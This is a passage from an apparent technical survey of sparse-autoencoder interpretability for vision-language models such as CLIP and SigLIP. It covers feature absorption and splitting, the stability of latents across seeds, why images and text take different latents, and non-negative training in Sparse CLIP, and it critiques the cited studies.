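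In the dog example, this loss favors absorption. If a level has room for only one of the two latents, the absorbing latent reconstructs a poodle perfectly, while either of the separate latents leaves a squared error of 1.

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the embeddings of images from CC3M, a collection of web images with captions. They used two transformer versions of CLIP, ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/16. These are their ImageNet results for dictionaries eight times as wide as the embedding. The third column gives the number of active latents that the reported zeros imply for the 6,144 latents of ViT-L/14:

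| Autoencoder | Zero activations | Implied active latents | Variance explained | Dead latents in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU ($\lambda=0.003$) | 64.9% | 2,157 | 99.6% | 0 |
| TopK ($k=64$) | 95.0% | 307 | 82.8% | 335 |
| TopK ($k=256$) | 90.0% | 614 | 98.9% | 296 |
| Matryoshka, reverse weighting | 82.9% | 1,051 | 99.3% | 4 |
| Matryoshka, uniform weighting | 74.8% | 1,548 | 99.8% | 22 |

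The sparsity reported in the table for the TopK autoencoders doesn't fit their settings, since an autoencoder with $k=64$ can't have more than 64 active latents. The autoencoders were probably sparser than reported.

The Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed the embeddings better than TopK and had fewer active latents than the ReLU autoencoder. But ViT-L/14's embedding has only 768 coordinates, so describing an image with over 1,000 active latents takes more numbers than the embedding itself. That makes good reconstruction unsurprising, and a list of 1,000 concepts doesn't explain much to a person.

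Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested how well each autoencoder worked when they kept only its largest activations. At the sparsest settings, the Matryoshka autoencoder was slightly worse than a TopK autoencoder trained with $k=32$. As they kept more activations, the TopK autoencoder soon stopped improving and the Matryoshka autoencoder overtook it. One Matryoshka dictionary can therefore work reasonably well at several levels of sparsity.

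They measured monosemanticity by the average cosine between decoder directions, which was 0.002 for both Matryoshka autoencoders and 0.002 or 0.003 for the others. This average is a poor measure of absorption. In the dog example, the two latents have a cosine of 0.71 after absorption. But even if every latent in a dictionary of 6,144 belonged to one such pair, the average over all 19 million pairs would rise by only about 0.0001.

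### Newer remedies

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns narrower latents to broader "parent" latents. A child latent can activate only if its parent does. If dog is the parent of poodle, the dog latent must be active whenever the poodle latent is. This rule doesn't prevent absorption between latents that aren't assigned to each other, so its effectiveness depends heavily on finding the right parents. During training, the method periodically moves inactive children to other parents.

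On the language model GPT2-small, this design had less splitting and absorption than TopK, and about as little as a Matryoshka autoencoder with nested groups of latents. It also reconstructed activations better than both. Its main drawback was having more dead latents.

Cao and colleagues also found that a latent can look like another's child without being related to it. In one dictionary, a latent for times such as "morning" activated weakly on words like "Republican" and "Democrat", so a political latent activated only when the time latent did. To rule out such pairs, they also require the decoder directions of both latents to align with a linear probe's estimate of the child's concept.

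Jin and colleagues keep the ordinary dictionary but add a penalty for using two similar latents. For latent $i$ and the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction, the penalty is

$$\rho_{ij}^2\left(\|z_i\|_2+\|z_j\|_2\right).$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between the two decoder directions, with negative values set to zero, and $\|z_i\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of latent $i$'s squared activations across the batch. In the dog example, the separate latents have decoder directions at right angles, so the penalty is zero. After absorption, $\rho_{ij}^2$ is 0.5 and the penalty is about 4.5 for a batch of 100 typical images, which can outweigh absorption's benefit to sparsity.

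The penalty may also affect concepts whose directions overlap in the model itself, such as dog and wolf. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it could suppress legitimate features with moderately similar directions.

In their tests on Gemma-2-2B, the penalty reduced splitting and absorption without making the reconstruction worse. Matryoshka autoencoders had even less of both, but their reconstructions were worse. The penalty also reduced absorption on two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B.

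| Method | Expected effect on absorption | Models on which the cited studies tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka with nested groups of latents | discourages it | CLIP and SigLIP (absorption not measured); language models (absorption reduced) |
| Matryoshka with nested active sets | may encourage it | CLIP (absorption not measured) |
| Tree SAE | prevents it between a parent and its children | GPT2-small |
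| C²R | penalises it | Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3-8B |

### Does a second dictionary find the same latents?

If splitting follows real divisions in the model, two dictionaries trained on the same activations should divide concepts in similar ways. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) tested how similar such dictionaries are in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*. They trained five BatchTopK autoencoders, each with 4,096 latents, on the same embeddings from SigLIP2, a successor to SigLIP. The embeddings came from COCO, a set of captioned photos. The autoencoders differed only in their random seeds.

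To compare two dictionaries, they matched each latent in one with exactly one latent in the other, choosing the matches that gave the highest average cosine:

$$\text{Stability}(D,D')=\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)}.$$

Here $c$ is the number of latents, $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are decoder directions in the two dictionaries, and $\pi$ is the matching. The average was 0.16 for all latents, but 0.92 for just the 512 latents with the highest average activation in each dictionary. Those 512 latents accounted for about 99% of the total activation.

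If the 512 latents match equally well in the full comparison, the other 3,584 have an average cosine of about 0.05. That is no better than chance, since the best matching between two sets of 3,584 random directions in 768 dimensions would average roughly 0.1. Some of the 3,584 latents may never activate, and if so, their directions mean little.

Other rarely used latents do represent recognisable concepts. Papadimitriou and colleagues found latents for yaks and for Valentine's Day hearts, while the common latents represented concepts such as "red" and "two women". A latent's average activation depends on how often its concept appears, so a small share of the total activation doesn't make a concept unimportant. On average, the less-used latents had about 1/700 of the activation of the top 512, so there is little pressure on training to find the same ones each time.

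The lack of a yak latent in a dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent yaks, because a dictionary trained with another seed might have one. For a particular rare concept, a linear probe trained on labelled photos is probably a better test. In Chanin and colleagues' experiments, no dictionary's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also varied the ratio of image to text embeddings in the training data from 5:1 to 1:5. They report that the most active latents stayed similar. But they base this on two-dimensional maps of the dictionaries, so it is less precise than the comparison between seeds.

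### When are two latents the same?

A one-to-one matching can exaggerate the differences between dictionaries. If one dictionary has a single latent for dogs and another has three latents for different breeds, at least two of the three have no good match, even though both dictionaries cover the same animals.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three criteria for whether two latents are the same:

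- Their decoder directions are similar.
- They activate on the same inputs, in the same proportions.
- Removing either one changes the model's output in the same way.

Two latents can match on one of these criteria and differ on another. If dogs and leashes always appeared together, a dog latent and a leash latent could have identical activations but decoder directions at right angles. A latent for dogs indoors and a latent for dogs outdoors could have the same decoder direction but never activate together. Latents with the same activations but different directions may still affect the output identically if later layers map both directions to the same vector.

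Suvorikova and colleagues let each latent partly match several latents in the other dictionary, because some latents have no single partner. They give each latent a weight proportional to its mean squared activation. An algorithm then distributes the weights of one dictionary over the latents of the other, favoring pairs with similar activations. The result shows what share of each latent corresponds to each latent in the other dictionary.

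Suppose one dictionary has a latent that responds equally to all dogs, and another splits the same signal into one latent for poodles and one for other breeds. With the frequencies from the earlier example, the general latent's activation similarity is 0.58 with the poodle latent and 0.82 with the latent for other breeds, so a threshold of 0.9 would find no match. In Suvorikova and colleagues' simplified model of splitting, one third of the general latent corresponds to the poodle latent and two thirds to the latent for other breeds, so together they account for all of it.

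These shares aren't symmetric, which a simple yes-or-no match would not show. In one small language model, two dictionaries each had a latent that responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". Nearly 99% of the first latent corresponded to the second, but the shared part made up only about 55% of the second. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that the shares depend on the inputs and the algorithm's settings, and don't show that two latents have the same meaning or effect.

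They also measured which latents caused the differences between seeds in three small language models, GPT2-small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M. The least active latents, with 10% of the total weight, accounted for 28–40% of the difference, while the most active latents, with half of the weight, accounted for only 16–29%. This agrees with the SigLIP2 result that rarely used latents vary most, although the frequently used ones also varied.

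### Real finer concepts or an artefact?

Researchers disagree about whether splitting is a defect. Jin and colleagues argue that it hides the general concept and wastes latents that could represent something new. Chanin and colleagues point out that either one broad latent or several narrow ones may be more useful, depending on the purpose.

A wider dictionary can reveal a real distinction in the model. In the dog example, the model has a separate poodle direction. A dictionary with only one latent for all dogs would minimise its reconstruction error by tilting that latent about 22 degrees towards poodle. The latent would look like a general dog latent, but its direction would be partly specific to poodles. A narrow dictionary can therefore distort the model's broad concepts.

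A dictionary can split a concept across several latents even when the concept has only one direction. For example, it could use one latent for dogs indoors and another for dogs outdoors, with identical decoder directions. The reconstruction, the L1 penalty and the number of active latents would be the same as with a single dog latent, so the training objective doesn't discourage the split if the dictionary has latents to spare.

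Other evidence suggests that exactly how a concept is divided among latents depends on the dictionary. According to Suvorikova and colleagues, Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different widths and found no canonical set of latents. A latent for poodles is more likely to reflect a real distinction if it reappears in dictionaries trained with other seeds and widths, and if its direction differs from that of the general dog latent. The strongest evidence would be that changing the activation along the difference between these two directions makes the model favor captions about poodles over captions about other breeds.

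Absorption is more clearly an artefact when the model represents dogs the same way for all breeds, as in the artificial examples. In that case, the dog latent fails to activate on poodles only because of the sparsity penalty. But the model itself can have similar gaps, as in CLIP's United States neuron, and no change to an autoencoder's training would remove those.

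## Why do images and text use different features for one concept?

A dictionary can also split a concept by modality, with one latent that responds to baseball in photos and another to baseball in captions. This happens even though contrastive training rewards a model for placing a photo and its caption close together. The split comes partly from how autoencoders choose their active latents, and probably also from the models themselves, which seem to represent the same concept along different directions in images and text.

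### Most latents favor one modality

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained autoencoders on the embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, a model that learns by predicting the next piece of its input rather than by contrast. For each latent, they computed a modality score, which is the share of its average activation that comes from images:

$$\text{Modality score}_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}[z_i]}.$$

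Each latent has a score from 0 (it responds only to text) to 1 (it responds only to images). In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1, with a smaller number around 0.5. When the researchers weighted each latent by its average activation, almost none of the weight was around 0.5.

A latent could score 0.5 without representing the same concept in both modalities. For example, it could respond to dogs in photos and teapots in captions.

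A looser definition of a shared latent gives a very different count. In *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) counted a latent as active for a modality if it responded to at least one of 10,000 test inputs. In a standard autoencoder for CLIP's embeddings of COCO, 5,364 of 8,192 latents were active for both images and text. The two results are compatible because a latent that responds equally strongly to 1,000 photos and a single caption counts as active for both, but has a modality score of 0.999.

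When Papadimitriou and colleagues varied the ratio of image to text embeddings used to train the dictionary, the modality with more training data received more latents, although the most active latents stayed similar. The number of latents for each modality therefore partly reflects the training mix, but an unbalanced mix can't explain the split between image and text latents.

### Neutral directions that respond to one modality

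A text-only latent could have a direction that distinguishes text from images. To check this, Papadimitriou and colleagues projected image and text embeddings onto each latent's direction and measured how accurately the projections separated the two modalities. An accuracy of 100% means the direction completely separates the modalities, while 50% means it carries no linear information about modality.

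Many of the most active latents had accuracies near 100%. But a substantial number of latents had accuracies close to 50%, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, so their directions were almost orthogonal to the subspace that encodes modality.

Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the sparsifying step, which keeps only the largest scores. Suppose a latent's score before this step has a standard deviation of 1 in both modalities and an average of 0 for images and 0.5 for captions. The best cutoff on this score identifies the modality correctly only 60% of the time. But if the score has to exceed 3 to be among the largest, the latent is active on 0.62% of captions and 0.13% of images, or almost five times as often on captions.

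Competition from other latents can make the difference much larger. If images strongly activate many other latents, this latent's score might have to exceed 4 to be among the largest for an image. It would then be active about 200 times as often on captions as on images, even though its scores still barely distinguish the two.

Another possible explanation is that a latent's encoder and decoder directions differ, so the encoder direction may not be neutral even when the decoder direction is.

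### How separate latents can still match a photo to its caption

If photos and captions activate different latents, the latents' directions must still make matching pairs similar. Papadimitriou and colleagues measure each pair's contribution with a bridge score:

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,(d_i\cdot d_j).$$

The average is over matched image-caption pairs. A pair of latents scores highly if their decoder directions are similar and one is active on the image when the other is active on the caption. The formula closely resembles the one for effective interference, except that the two latents' activations come from different inputs.

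Ignoring the decoder's bias, the bridge scores of all pairs add up to the average similarity between the reconstructed images and their captions. Suppose a photo activates an image latent for surfboards at 0.5 and its caption activates a text latent for surfboards at 0.4. If the two latents' directions have a cosine of 0.6, the pair adds 0.12 to the similarity. A text latent for teapots, equally active but with a cosine of 0.05 to the image latent, would add only 0.01. CLIP can therefore score the surfboard caption higher even if no latent responds to surfboards in both modalities.

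These links often connect more than two latents. An image latent for surfboards had high bridge scores with text latents for several kinds of description, and a text latent for bananas was linked to image latents for bananas in different settings.

A high bridge score can also come from latents that don't help with matching. Suppose one latent is active at strength 1 on every image and another at strength 1 on every caption, and their cosine is 0.1. Their bridge score is 0.1, while two surfboard latents that are active together at strength 1 on 1% of pairs, with a cosine of 0.6, score only 0.006. But the first two latents add the same amount to every similarity, so they don't make the right caption rank any higher.

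### One concept, two directions

Lee and colleagues argue that the split has a cause in the model. Their theory describes an image embedding $x$ and its caption's embedding $y$ as

$$x=\sum_i z_i\,\phi_i,\qquad y=\sum_i z_i\,\psi_i.$$

Each concept has the same strength $z_i$ in both, but its image direction $\phi_i$ can differ from its text direction $\psi_i$.

To estimate these directions, they trained one autoencoder on COCO images and another on COCO captions. They then correlated the activations of every image latent with those of every text latent on matching image-caption pairs. Unlike the bridge score, a correlation isn't inflated by latents that are always active. A high correlation suggests that two latents represent the same concept, so for each highly correlated pair of latents, the researchers measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the two directions.

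One pair responded to baseball, with a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine distance of 0.42, which means the two directions are about 55 degrees apart. A pair for policemen had a distance of 0.50. Distances tended to be smaller when correlations were higher, but they still centred above zero for correlations of at least 0.8. This held in CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, and in larger versions of all four. MetaCLIP and OpenCLIP are the same kind of model as CLIP, trained on other data.

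If a concept's image and text directions differ, the reconstruction loss favors using two latents. Lee and colleagues prove that giving each direction its own latent brings the error close to zero when concepts are rare and there are at least two latents per concept. The loss does not reward a latent for covering both modalities.

Sharing a latent has a cost. In a simplified version of their theory with only one concept, the best shared direction lies halfway between the image and text directions. If $\rho$ is the cosine between them, the squared error in each modality is

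$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[z^2].$$

The image and text latents for baseball have a cosine similarity of 0.58, so merging them into one would lose 21% of the mean squared activation in each modality, while keeping both loses none.

When latents are scarce, directions have to share, but not necessarily with the same concept in the other modality. Suppose a dictionary has two latents for baseball and cricket, and the four directions have these invented cosines:

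| Pair of directions | Cosine |
|---|---|
| baseball photos and cricket photos | 0.70 |
| baseball captions and cricket captions | 0.70 |
| photos and captions of the same sport | 0.58 |
| photos of one sport and captions of the other | 0.40 |

If all four directions are equally common and never occur together, using one latent per sport leaves an average error of 0.21. Using one latent for photos of both sports and another for captions of both leaves only 0.15. Training would therefore produce latents that are polysemantic but still split by modality. Lee and colleagues' theorem shows that, in general, the best grouping depends on the directions and strengths of the concepts, not on their meaning.

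### Training latents to respond to both modalities

Two groups changed the training loss to encourage shared latents. Kaushik and colleagues first proved that if a split dictionary can reconstruct a set of aligned pairs, so can another dictionary in which each image shares some latents with its caption.

In the baseball pair, for example, the text direction equals 0.58 times the image direction plus 0.81 times a new direction at right angles to it. A caption can therefore activate the image latent at 0.58 and a new latent at 0.81 and still be reconstructed perfectly. The proof allows one extra active latent per input and one extra direction for every image-caption pair. With millions of pairs, the dictionary would be enormous, so the result doesn't show that a dictionary of practical size could do the same.

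Their group-sparse loss adds the following penalty to the reconstruction errors of an image and its caption:

$$\lambda\sum_i\sqrt{\big(z_i^{\text{image}}\big)^2+\big(z_i^{\text{text}}\big)^2}.$$

The sum is 1.41 if both inputs activate the same latent at strength 1, and 2 if they activate two different latents at that strength. In the full method, each training step also hides the same random subset of latents from the image and the caption, so both must be encoded with the remaining latents.

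They tested the method on CLIP and SigLIP2, among other models, by counting how many latents responded to each modality:

| Model and data | Training method | Images only | Text only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, COCO | standard | 2,118 | 652 | 5,364 | 58 |
| CLIP, COCO | group-sparse | 625 | 541 | 6,987 | 39 |
| CLIP, COCO | group-sparse with masking | 603 | 635 | 6,909 | 45 |
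| SigLIP2, CC3M | standard | 1,590 | 2,234 | 3,206 | 5,258 |
| SigLIP2, CC3M | group-sparse | 1,286 | 2,140 | 6,584 | 2,278 |
| SigLIP2, CC3M | group-sparse with masking | 1,346 | 2,095 | 6,972 | 1,875 |

In SigLIP2, much of the increase in shared latents came from latents that had previously responded to nothing.

Kaushik and colleagues also ran zero-shot classification on the latent activations instead of the embeddings. If the dictionary were completely split, every image would have a similarity of zero to every class name. For CLIP, ImageNet accuracy was 30.3% with a standard autoencoder, 35.4% with the group-sparse loss and 37.3% with masking as well. The original embeddings reached 68.6%, so the sparse activations lost a lot of the information that links images to text. The gain was smaller for SigLIP2, from 45.1% to 48.1%.

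Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, start from what they call the Iso-Energy assumption. If a latent represents a concept that images and text share, its average squared activation should be the same in both. This is a weak test of shared meaning, since a latent for dogs in photos and teapots in captions could pass it. Their training loss is stricter because it compares each image with its own caption:

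$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(z^{\text{image}},z^{\text{text}})\big].$$

They chose a small weight $\beta$, about 0.0001, to preserve reconstruction. They also used matching pursuit, which selects active latents one at a time, each explaining part of what the previous ones left unexplained.

Dhimoïla and colleagues first tested the loss on artificial data with known concepts. When shared concepts had the same direction in both modalities, adding the loss raised the autoencoder's accuracy in recovering the pattern of active concepts from 0.29 to 0.52. When the directions differed, accuracy was about 0.82 with or without the loss. They take this as evidence that the loss doesn't produce spurious shared latents. If Lee and colleagues are right about the directions of concepts like baseball, the result also suggests that the loss may do little for those concepts.

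Lee and colleagues' theory offers an explanation. With one concept, and a version of this loss that doesn't normalise the activations, sharing a latent becomes worthwhile only if the weight exceeds

$$\frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}.$$

The threshold is zero for identical directions, so even a tiny weight merges them. For the baseball pair, the threshold is 0.53. This is thousands of times the weight Dhimoïla and colleagues used, although the two versions of the loss aren't on exactly the same scale.

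If the activation is always 1, the group-sparse loss merges the baseball pair at weights between 0.57 and 1.26. At higher weights, the penalty sets both latents to zero. These thresholds shrink in proportion to the activation. In an embedding of length one with 32 equally active latents at right angles, each activation would be about 0.18. Kaushik and colleagues' weight of 0.05 would then merge only directions with a cosine above about 0.8.

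On real models, Dhimoïla and colleagues' loss changed the dictionaries considerably, with little effect on reconstruction. The third column gives the ratio of the image-text alignment that shared latents explain to the alignment that single-modality latents explain. The last column gives the loss of retrieval performance after removing all the single-modality latents. Each cell shows the result without and then with the alignment loss:

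| Model | Variance explained | Alignment ratio | Loss in retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.9%, 83.7% | 0.33, 4.23 | 0.224, 0.125 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 79.3%, 78.7% | 1.57, 4.09 | 0.039, 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP | 75.4%, 74.2% | 4.07, 16.02 | 0.037, 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 75.5%, 74.7% | 8.74, 16.58 | 0.001, 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 78.8%, 78.4% | 1.37, 2.18 | 0.023, 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 88.4%, 88.5% | 0.71, 1.48 | 0.007, −0.006 |

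Dhimoïla and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that shared latents carry the entire alignment between images and text. In SigLIP2, a ratio of 1.48 would mean that shared latents explain about 60% of the alignment. In the smaller CLIP model, removing the single-modality latents noticeably hurt retrieval. The ratio rose more than tenfold only in that CLIP model, although they describe the increase as occurring across models.

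In their dictionaries, a few very active single-modality latents mainly encode whether an input is an image or a text. Removing all the single-modality latents nearly closed the modality gap while largely preserving retrieval. Removing them from text also helped when the text was used to edit an image query. For example, one can search for a sapphire by adding the embedding of a text like "is not red but blue" to the embedding of a ruby photo, but the result usually lies far from any real image embedding. When the researchers added only the text's shared latents, a score for how clearly such queries stood out from real images fell from 0.97 to 0.77 in CLIP ViT-B/32 and from 0.99 to 0.61 in SigLIP2. The tests used reconstructions, which miss between 11% and 26% of the variance in the original embeddings.

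Their account differs from that of Papadimitriou and colleagues, who explain alignment by links between single-modality latents. The same embeddings can fit both accounts. Each baseball direction could be the sum of a shared direction with weight 0.76 and a modality-specific one with weight 0.65, which gives the observed cosine of $0.76^2=0.58$. A shared latent for each concept uses fewer latents if many concepts have the same modality-specific part, because a few extra latents can represent that part for all of them. If every concept has its own modality-specific part, two separate latents per concept are simpler.

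### Matching latents after training

Lee and colleagues avoid the drawbacks of a shared autoencoder by training separate ones for images and text, each on reconstruction alone. They then pair each image latent with one text latent, choosing the pairs that maximize the sum of their correlations. This step only renumbers the text latents, so their directions and the reconstructions stay the same.

They compared this method with an ordinary shared autoencoder and with both alignment losses. All methods had the same total number of parameters and 32 active latents per input. The autoencoders learned from CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings of CC3M. Recall@1 is the percentage of COCO images for which a correct caption ranks first, or of captions for which the right image does, when one compares latent activations:

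| Method | Reconstruction error | Image-to-text Recall@1 | Text-to-image Recall@1 | ImageNet zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared autoencoder | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7% |
| Shared, with Iso-Energy loss | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0% |
| Shared, with group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6% |
| Separate, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1% |
| Separate, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1% |

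Matching achieved an image-to-text Recall@1 of 16.0, more than double the best alternative's 7.1. The group-sparse loss was slightly ahead on zero-shot classification, with 26.6% against 25.1%. It also had the largest reconstruction error, as the theory predicts for merged directions, but the penalty may cause part of that error by shrinking activations in general.

Lee and colleagues' comparison doesn't reproduce either rival method in full. They added the losses to TopK autoencoders, whereas Dhimoïla and colleagues used matching pursuit. Lee and colleagues also don't mention the random masking that improved Kaushik and colleagues' results.

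The advantage of matching depends on the model and on the number of active latents:

| Model and active latents | Recall@1, matched | Recall@1, best alternative | Zero-shot, matched | Zero-shot, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 16 | 13.3 | 5.1 | 22.9% | 20.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 64 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 19.3% | 33.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 32 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 35.9% | 45.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, 32 | 21.0 | 10.1 | 29.2% | 34.3% |
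| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, 32 | 27.4 | 27.1 | 42.4% | 53.9% |

The recall figures are for image-to-text retrieval. The group-sparse loss was the best zero-shot alternative in every case. In both larger models, even the ordinary shared autoencoder classified images better than the matched pair. One possible reason is that the correlations come from web captions, which may rarely mention some ImageNet classes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that matching may be less accurate when images and captions correspond only loosely.

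They also used the matched latents to steer image searches. For each of COCO's 80 object categories, they found the text latent whose average activation differed most between captions that mentioned the object and captions that didn't. They added the direction of its matched latent in the image autoencoder to the embeddings of 100 images without the object, then retrieved the images closest to each changed embedding.

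Matched latents ranked images of the target object higher than either alignment loss did. This supports the matching, because the researchers chose the latents using captions alone and then tested them on images. The test doesn't measure whether the retrieved images still resemble the original in other ways. Adding a dog direction strongly enough could retrieve dogs whatever the original image showed.

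### Do the directions really differ?

The two baseball directions are estimates from separately trained autoencoders, and errors in the estimates make the distance between the directions look larger. Suppose CLIP used one direction for baseball in both modalities, and each estimate had a cosine of 0.76 with it. If the errors were unrelated, the two estimates would have a cosine of about 0.58 with each other, which is what Lee and colleagues found.

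Papadimitriou and colleagues compared seeds and found an average cosine of 0.92 for the most active latents, which gives a rough idea of how large estimation errors are. Baseball is common in COCO, so its latents may be about as reliable. In that case, estimation error alone would produce a distance of 0.08, and the true cosine between the image and text directions would be about $0.58/0.92=0.63$, so most of the measured distance would be real.

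For rare concepts, estimation error could explain the entire distance between image and text features. The average of 0.16 for all latents corresponds to a distance of 0.84 even without any difference in modality. Lee and colleagues suggest that contrastive training aligns frequently active concepts more strongly than rare ones. But estimation error would also produce larger distances for rare concepts, so observing them wouldn't confirm this explanation.

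Some errors could also recur with every seed. Baseball photos usually show a grass field, which captions often leave out. If the image latent combined the baseball and grass directions equally, and those directions were at right angles, its cosine with the baseball direction would be 0.71. CLIP would then seem to have different image and text directions for baseball even if it had only one.

The two latents may not represent quite the same concept, either. If each is either on or off and is active on 3% of the photo-caption pairs, a correlation of 0.67 means that about a third of the photos that activate the image latent have captions that don't activate the text latent. Latent pairs with higher correlations are better evidence, and their distances are also above zero.

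Lee and colleagues argue from the modality gap that images and text use different directions for the same concept. In their theory, an image and its caption would have identical embeddings if every concept had the same direction in both. But this assumes that the image and caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths. A photo usually shows much more than its caption mentions, so the embeddings could differ even if all shared concepts had identical directions.

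A simple control would be to train two autoencoders on the same images with different seeds, match their latents by correlation, and measure the distances in the same way. If the baseball latents were only 0.05 apart between the two image autoencoders but 0.42 apart between images and text, estimation error that varies by seed could explain little of the distance between images and text. To rule out errors that recur with every seed, one could estimate the baseball direction without an autoencoder, using pairs of photos and pairs of captions that differ only in whether they include baseball.

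## Does sparsity during training keep concepts apart?

A sparse autoencoder has to find separate concepts in a model that was not trained to separate them. The alternative is to change the training so that the model's own coordinates represent concepts. Such a model needs no separate dictionary, so any mixing of concepts in its features comes from the model itself.

### Why non-negative coordinates are harder to mix

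In the earlier example of a rotated pair, cellphone lay along (0.71, 0.71) and ruler along (−0.71, 0.71), which requires a negative coordinate. If all coordinates are zero or positive, the terms of a dot product cannot cancel, so two vectors are at right angles only if no coordinate is positive in both. Under this constraint, a model that gives a cellphone photo and the caption "a ruler" a similarity of zero must use different coordinates for them.

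Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, turned this idea into a training method. They apply a ReLU to the encoder's output and otherwise keep the contrastive loss. Their theory uses the spectral contrastive loss, which is simpler than CLIP's. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that image $i$ and caption $j$ form a real pair, and let $p_i$ and $q_j$ be the overall probabilities of the image and the caption. The loss is then

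$$-2\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,x_i\cdot y_j+\sum_{i,j}p_iq_j\,(x_i\cdot y_j)^2=\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{P_{ij}}{\sqrt{p_iq_j}}-\sqrt{p_iq_j}\;x_i\cdot y_j\right)^2-\text{const}.$$

The right side is the error of a matrix factorisation, which approximates the suitably scaled table of pair probabilities by the product of a matrix of image vectors and a matrix of text vectors. The ReLU makes both matrices non-negative, so training performs non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method known for finding interpretable parts such as regions of a face.

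Suppose half of all pairs show a cellphone and the other half show a ruler. The error is zero if matching pairs have a dot product of 2 and the others have a dot product of 0. Without the ReLU, any rotation of a solution is also a solution. With the ReLU and two coordinates, one coordinate has to represent cellphones and the other rulers, and only their order and scale can vary.

For larger problems with pairs of images, Wang and colleagues prove that the solution is unique up to the order and scale of the coordinates if every class has at least one pure example, an input that belongs to that class alone. Any other solution must be a rotation or reflection of the first, and the pure examples ensure that the matrix for this transformation has no negative entries. The only rotations and reflections that meet this condition are those that reorder the coordinates. A similar argument works for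 images and captions if every class has both a pure photo and a pure caption.

Without pure examples, some rotation is still possible. If every photo contained both objects, with vectors between (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), one could rotate them all by up to 37 degrees in either direction without making any coordinate negative. Wang and colleagues checked whether CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, contains pure examples. The 16 purest images each had two active coordinates, so the condition held only approximately.

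The theory also assumes that each matching pair comes from a single class. A photo of a dog on a beach might then belong to a class of dogs on beaches, with its own coordinate, rather than activating separate coordinates for dogs and beaches. Non-negativity therefore separates clusters of similar pairs, which may not match the concepts a person would name.

In experiments on images alone, the method mostly worked as predicted. When Wang and colleagues paired CIFAR-10 images by class, activation was concentrated in about ten coordinates, one for each class. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, they measured how much information each feature carries that the other features lack. The score for the best 100 features rose from 0.69 to 3.87, but the average over all features rose only from 0.47 to 0.48.

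### How Sparse CLIP works

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, applied the idea to a full-size vision-language model. They changed only the end of each encoder:

1. A linear projection maps the encoder's output to 55,296 coordinates, 72 times the usual 768.
2. A ReLU sets the negative coordinates to zero.
3. The ordinary contrastive loss compares the resulting image and text vectors by cosine similarity.

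The result resembles the encoder half of a sparse autoencoder, but it has no decoder and is trained without a reconstruction error or an explicit sparsity penalty.

The contrastive loss alone can make the vectors sparse. If two non-negative vectors each had a random half of their coordinates active at equal strength, their cosine would average about 0.5. With 1% active, it would average about 0.01. Training lowers the similarity of mismatched pairs, so it favors vectors with few active features in common.

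The extra width compensates for the ReLU, which makes every coordinate of the embedding non-negative. In a plane, three directions can be 120 degrees apart, but if their coordinates have to be non-negative, two of them are at most 45 degrees apart. A non-negative embedding therefore needs more coordinates to keep the same number of concepts apart.

### Width, ReLU and the logit scale

Before the large training runs, Qin and colleagues tested their design on a smaller model, ViT-B/32, trained on 15 million image-text pairs. Widening the embedding improved ImageNet accuracy only with the ReLU, although the ReLU lowered accuracy at the usual width. With the ReLU, the number of active features per input levelled off as the embedding widened, while every feature stayed active without it.

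Qin and colleagues also compared the ReLU with two alternatives, an L1 penalty and TopK, which kept 512 features. Both alternatives sharply reduced the number of active features from the start of training and ended with much lower accuracy. They suggest that the ReLU works better because sparsity develops gradually, which leaves the model more capacity to learn early on. But they report only one value of $k$ and no TopK run that starts with many active features and slowly reduces them. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) uses such a schedule to make the embeddings of already trained models sparse, so the same approach might help during training.

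Wang and colleagues also found that an L1 penalty did worse than the ReLU, though for a different reason. A penalty on a dense output shrinks small values but rarely makes them exactly zero. On CIFAR-10, only 0.03% of values became zero with the penalty, compared with 70% with the ReLU. Accuracy was 87.2% with the penalty and 88.6% with the ReLU.

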